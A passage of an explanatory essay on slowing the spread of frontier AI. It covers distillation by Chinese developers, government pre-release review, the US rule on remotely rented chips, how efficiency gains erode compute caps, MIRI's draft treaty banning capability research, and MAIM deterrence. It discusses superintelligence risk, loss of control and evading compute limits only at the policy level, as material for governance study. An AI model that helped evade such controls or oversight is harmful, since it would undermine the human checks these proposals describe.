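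That argument supports keeping particular discoveries secret much better than it supports a long pause in looking for them. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would simply do the research that Americans couldn't: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Some foreign cryptographers could also have their own work classified and lose access to it.

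The reported proposals would not stop anyone from publishing a better way to train a model. But the episode suggests that officials can sometimes get what they want from the few leading companies by asking, before settling whether they can legally demand it. They could make a similar request about a training method, and the public might not hear of it for months.

### Distillation and access before release

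American law is poorly suited to stopping distillation, because the copier usually pays for the answers it trains on. Trade-secret law permits reverse engineering, and US copyright generally doesn't protect machine-written text that has no human author. AI companies therefore rely mainly on their terms of service, which forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competitor. These terms are little help against a developer in China that used false names. Fake accounts and attempts to bypass technical limits might support a stronger claim, such as computer fraud, but the courts haven't settled how far such claims go.

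The US government has begun helping AI companies defend themselves against distillation. In April 2026 the White House's science office accused groups based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It promised to share information about these campaigns with AI companies and said it would look for ways to hold the groups accountable. By November The Business Times was treating the crackdown as a real threat to Chinese developers (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). The crackdown would be most effective if companies also identified their customers more carefully, since officials can't easily tell a distiller from a business that asks a model a lot of questions.

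The government also gets to see some models before the public does. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make companies report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. That order explicitly creates no licensing requirement.

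In practice, companies seem to have less choice. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime".

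These measures apply to finished models. They can delay rivals from seeing what a new model does and starting to distill it, which may extend the leading company's lead by a month or so. They don't require the company to keep its training methods secret, so a company waiting for permission to release a model could still publish a paper explaining how it made the model.

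## What else can be controlled once the knowledge is public?

People still need chips to use published AI research. Chips are easier to control than knowledge because few companies can make them and large data centres are hard to hide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on them. They think intelligence agencies could probably find any data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips, but that finding one with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult.

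Chip controls affect who can train a model much more than who can use it. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once the weights are public, a chip limit that would have prevented the training does little to prevent the model's use.

### The American rule on rented chips

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Some Chinese developers responded by renting American chips in other countries' data centres, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of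 "total processing performance". An H100 counts as about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, and those already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

At half their maximum speed, 760 H100s perform about 5.8 × 10^24 operations in three months, which is roughly what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. A Chinese developer could still train a model of that size on a cluster just under the limit, though it would need much more compute for experiments. It might also rent compute from several unconnected data centres. The rule is a bigger obstacle to training larger models.

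Chinese companies reportedly expect long delays. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people who say that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and that this gap could grow to a year or more if the company lost all access to overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November. Better safeguards against distillation had already delayed the model, and the new rule could push it into 2027.

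Both companies are looking for ways around these limits. Moonshot is trying to rent capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, while Z.ai has partly switched on a data centre that uses Chinese chips, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). In November Z.ai also released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights. Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion weights. If so, Z.ai is using a better algorithm to make up for a shortage of chips.

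Some restricted chips may also be reaching China directly. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned chips inside the country. Moonshot disputes the documents.

### How better algorithms wear away a compute limit

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a worldwide cap on training compute of 10^24 operations, about half of what the K2 team used to pretrain its largest model. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a training run at the cap would achieve what takes 10^24 × g^t operations with today's methods. To keep capabilities from rising, the cap would have to fall to 10^24 ÷ g^t.

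| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a run at the cap is worth today, threefold gains | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| What a run at the cap is worth today, sixfold gains | 6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Cap needed to hold capabilities steady, threefold gains | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| Cap needed to hold capabilities steady, sixfold gains | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

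A legal training run would match one of 10^26 operations after about 2.6 years if gains were sixfold a year, or 4.2 years if they were threefold. Kaplan's ceiling for most of 2026's Claude models is 10^26 operations.

Lowering the cap every year would work only while inspectors could find the clusters capable of reaching it. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10^22 operations in about a week. By the third year of sixfold gains, those 16 chips could reach the lowered cap in three and a half days. If the trend continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

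Progress could also be faster or less regular. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly gain that range from threefold to 60-fold, and at the 60-fold rate, progress would weaken the cap by a factor of 100 in under 14 months. A single discovery can bring years of progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years' progress at the threefold rate.

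On the other hand, a strict cap would probably erode more slowly than you would predict from the table. Researchers measured the rates in it while companies were running ever larger experiments and training small models on the outputs of big ones. A cap would restrict both, and the methods that work best at large scale would help less, so progress would probably slow, though nobody knows by how much.

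Proposals also differ widely on where to set the initial cap on computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four with strict caps, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Algorithmic efficiency would take 6.3 years to improve by that factor of a thousand if it rose threefold a year, or 3.9 years if it rose sixfold.

### A treaty against research

Scher and colleagues conclude that a cap on training can't last unless governments also restrict the research that weakens it. Their draft treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead the treaty, because a pause by one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the Chinese company closest behind would catch up in about six months.

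The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train
- methods of training across many small sites, or of otherwise evading the cap
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A technical body would sort restricted research into work scientists could do under supervision and work they couldn't do at all. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

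The draft treaty would ban publishing, funding, teaching or hosting prohibited research. It would not recall old papers, but any training run above 10^22 operations could use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would check the code on site and approve the run in writing. Anyone who discovered a prohibited method by accident would report it through a secure channel.

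To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. Countries could also ask for short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. However, the treaty's council, which would include both the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself, leaving the other to rely on its own spies.

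Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, make a broader demand in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so it should be illegal to continue publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques. They would also forbid anyone to own more than eight of 2024's best AI chips without international monitoring. The table shows why they target publication. Even if a government shuts down data centres, people can still use published techniques that don't require them.

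Scher and colleagues admit that governments were not ready to sign such a treaty in 2025. Members of the American and British legislatures have since proposed bills to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*), but these are still far from a treaty with China.

### Would a research ban work?

The biggest practical problem is that many useful experiments are small. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The draft treaty allows unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s, so inspectors would have to catch the researchers rather than find their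 hardware.

Detecting secret AI research may be feasible while people do most of the work. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, with perhaps a few hundred essential to frontier work. A government would have trouble hiring many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. Researchers also need larger experiments to find out which ideas work at scale, and these are easier to detect than small ones.

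A ban could also slow progress without stopping everyone. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress fell in proportion to effort, a cut to 10% would reduce the yearly gain from threefold to about 12% (3^0.1). Progress would then take 42 years, instead of 4.2, to weaken the cap by a factor of 100. If progress depended on the square root of effort, it would take about 13 years. Even 13 years would be a large delay, but both figures depend on a speculative guess about how researchers would respond.

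AI systems that do research could make these estimates irrelevant. Anyone can copy an AI system, and a small one can run on ordinary hardware, so a ban that relies on interviewing people would miss most of the research. Scher points out that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but inspectors would first have to find the systems. Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research, because no country could convince its rivals that it had deleted every copy. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest there may be little time left.

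A ban would also hold back a lot of useful science. A cheaper way to train general-purpose models would often make medical models cheaper too, and a more efficient chip saves electricity whatever it is used for. Some safety research, such as work on RLHF, would be hard to classify. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They defend it as the only way to prevent superintelligence from arriving too early, so their case depends on how dangerous and how close one thinks superintelligence is.

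Giving officials the power to decide which algorithms people may study, and to question scientists about their work, invites abuse. A government could classify a critic's research as dangerous or use inspections to steal secrets. Scher and colleagues propose narrow powers and shared international control. They also argue that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That would be worse than intrusive inspections, but the argument is weak for anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon. In the United States, a ban on publication would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which a treaty can't override.

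*Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, instead proposes a deal between the United States and China under which all AI researchers could see each other's code, designs and results. The two countries could then discuss anything that worried them and perhaps agree to ban it. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) calls this level of openness "truly radical". Sharing research would make secret progress harder, but if the deal collapsed, each country would have all of the other's methods and could race from nearly the same position.

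### Deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that countries can restrain each other without a research ban. They expect that a country that saw a rival trying to dominate the world through AI would sabotage the project. It might begin with a secret cyberattack and, if that failed, bomb the data centre. Knowing this, neither country would try to dominate the other. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

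The strategy has two other parts. Countries would keep AI that could be used as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors, partly by controlling chips and securing model weights. They would also compete by using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces. Ordinary researchers could keep publishing, since deterrence depends on finding and damaging a rival's project and doesn't require keeping research secret from the rival.

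However, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would depend on missiles alone if developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage. A country might then have to choose between letting its rival build superintelligence and risking nuclear war. The MIRI draft also allows military attacks on data centres as a last resort, so it doesn't avoid this danger, but it would give countries inspections, a way to settle disputes and sanctions to try first.

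Publishing more efficient algorithms would gradually weaken deterrence under MAIM, just as it would weaken a compute cap. A country can threaten a data centre that holds 100,000 chips because it knows where the building is. If the same work needed only a few hundred chips in an ordinary office, the country might not find the project in time.

### Sharing models without methods

A country or company that can use a good model has less reason to build its own. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane recommended that a developer share its model by keeping it on the developer's own computers and letting people use it through a controlled interface. The developer can then refuse dangerous requests, block abusive customers and correct mistakes after release, none of which is possible once people have downloaded the weights. It can also give trusted researchers deeper access than ordinary customers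 get.

Most leading closed models already work this way. A treaty could use the same approach to attract members. The MIRI draft would let existing models keep running, and it suggests offering access to AI infrastructure to countries that join.

Distillation is a serious limit on structured access. Constantin reports that Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. Anthropic and OpenAI slowed Moonshot down by making their models harder to copy, but it then reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's. Stopping distillation would require every company with a sufficiently good model to have similar safeguards and keep its weights private.

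Structured access also leaves the model's owner in charge. A hospital or government that depends on someone else's model can lose access because of a price rise, a political dispute or a bankruptcy. Some countries will build their own models to avoid that risk, and structured access can't stop them if they have the chips and the published methods.

### Preparing for spread

All these measures give defenders time to prepare. The leading developers usually reach a dangerous ability first, so they can warn the people at risk before others catch up. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, giving selected organisations a model with exceptional hacking ability so that they could secure their software. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) calls the project an attempt to forestall a coming cybersecurity crisis.

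The time to fix vulnerable systems may be short, because open-weight models have often matched the hacking abilities of earlier models within months. A few months is enough to patch a web browser but not to replace the control systems of power stations and hospitals. Slow repairs therefore have to begin before anyone has built the AI that makes them urgent.

The most dependable defences work no matter who has the AI or how they got it. Banks can confirm large payments through a second channel, so that a faked voice isn't enough to authorise one. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders for sequences from dangerous viruses. Governments can store protective equipment and improve the ventilation of public buildings, which would also help in a natural epidemic.

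Scher and colleagues doubt that such defences are enough. An attack can be cheap but very expensive to defend against, as may be true of biological weapons, and superintelligence might invent attacks that nobody has prepared for. Defences also help little if people lose control of the AI itself. They are most useful against the misuse of AI systems not much more capable than today's. Published methods and cheaper compute will also put these systems within many people's reach soonest.
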